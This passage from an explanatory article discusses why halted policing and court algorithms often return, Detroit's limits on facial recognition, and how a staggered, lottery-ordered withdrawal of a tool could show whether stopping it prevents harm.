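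Halted systems return often enough that Chappidi and Singh had to exclude a number of cases from their sample. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Johnson and colleagues call this "reincarnation" and note that a vendor that loses one city as a customer can usually keep selling to others.

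Detroit chose strict limits instead of a ban. Police there may use facial recognition only for violent crimes and home invasions, and never as the sole basis for an arrest. They ran nine searches in 2025, and one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. All nine were for Black men. The limits may have prevented many false matches, but if the technology is less accurate for Black people, every remaining search still carried a higher risk of one.

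### A design that could show prevention

To find out whether a stop prevented harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The usual method compares the change in places that stopped with the change in places that did not:

effect = (after − before, where the tool stopped) − (after − before, where it continued)

In Chicago's year-on-year figures, the difference between the two changes is −2.36 − (−1.10), or −1.26 minutes. The method works only if both kinds of place would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when a city has put its sensors in the most violent neighborhoods. Comparing cities before and after they lift a ban has a similar flaw, because if councils bring a tool back when crime is at its peak, crime will probably fall afterward whether or not the tool works.

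An agency can largely avoid this problem by withdrawing a tool in stages, in an order chosen by lottery. Suppose a police force with 12 districts switches off its forecasting software in three of them each quarter. For the first nine months, researchers can compare districts that have stopped with districts that have not, under the same seasons, laws and citywide trends. There are 369,600 possible orders, so researchers can check whether the result under the actual order is larger than almost all of the others would have given by chance. With only two districts there are two possible orders, so even a large result could easily be chance.

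By the usual formula for comparing counts, the force would also need about 1,500 street searches in the districts that still have the tool, and slightly fewer in those that do not, to detect a 10% fall in searches. In practice it would need more, because the number of searches in each district also varies from month to month for many other reasons.

Most agencies do not keep the records that such a study needs. They would have to include:

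- at least a year of monthly figures from before the first switch-off, for every district
- every stop, search and arrest, with its place, its result and the person's ethnicity
- whether the tool prompted it
- crimes that residents reported, kept apart from those that patrols discovered
- complaints, and what officers used in place of the tool

A tool that scores individuals can be tested by randomizing case by case, as in the Dane County bail experiment. A court that planned to drop a score could hide it from the judge in a random half of cases during the last months of its use. Because no one can observe what people kept in jail would have done if released, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) assumes that release never makes a person less likely to commit a new crime. That seems reasonable over the short period before a trial.

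People in the last districts to stop using the tool stay exposed to something the agency already believes is harmful. If the harm is severe, the agency should switch the tool off everywhere at once and accept weaker evidence. But when staff need months to learn a new procedure, some districts have to wait anyway, and choosing their order by lottery adds no further delay. Officers may also move between districts or remember where the software used to send them, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

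The Dutch police may have accidentally run something close to this experiment when they began phasing out the Crime Anticipation System in December 2025. If their teams stopped using it on different dates, and the police kept records of patrols, stops and reported crime for each team, researchers could compare the teams.
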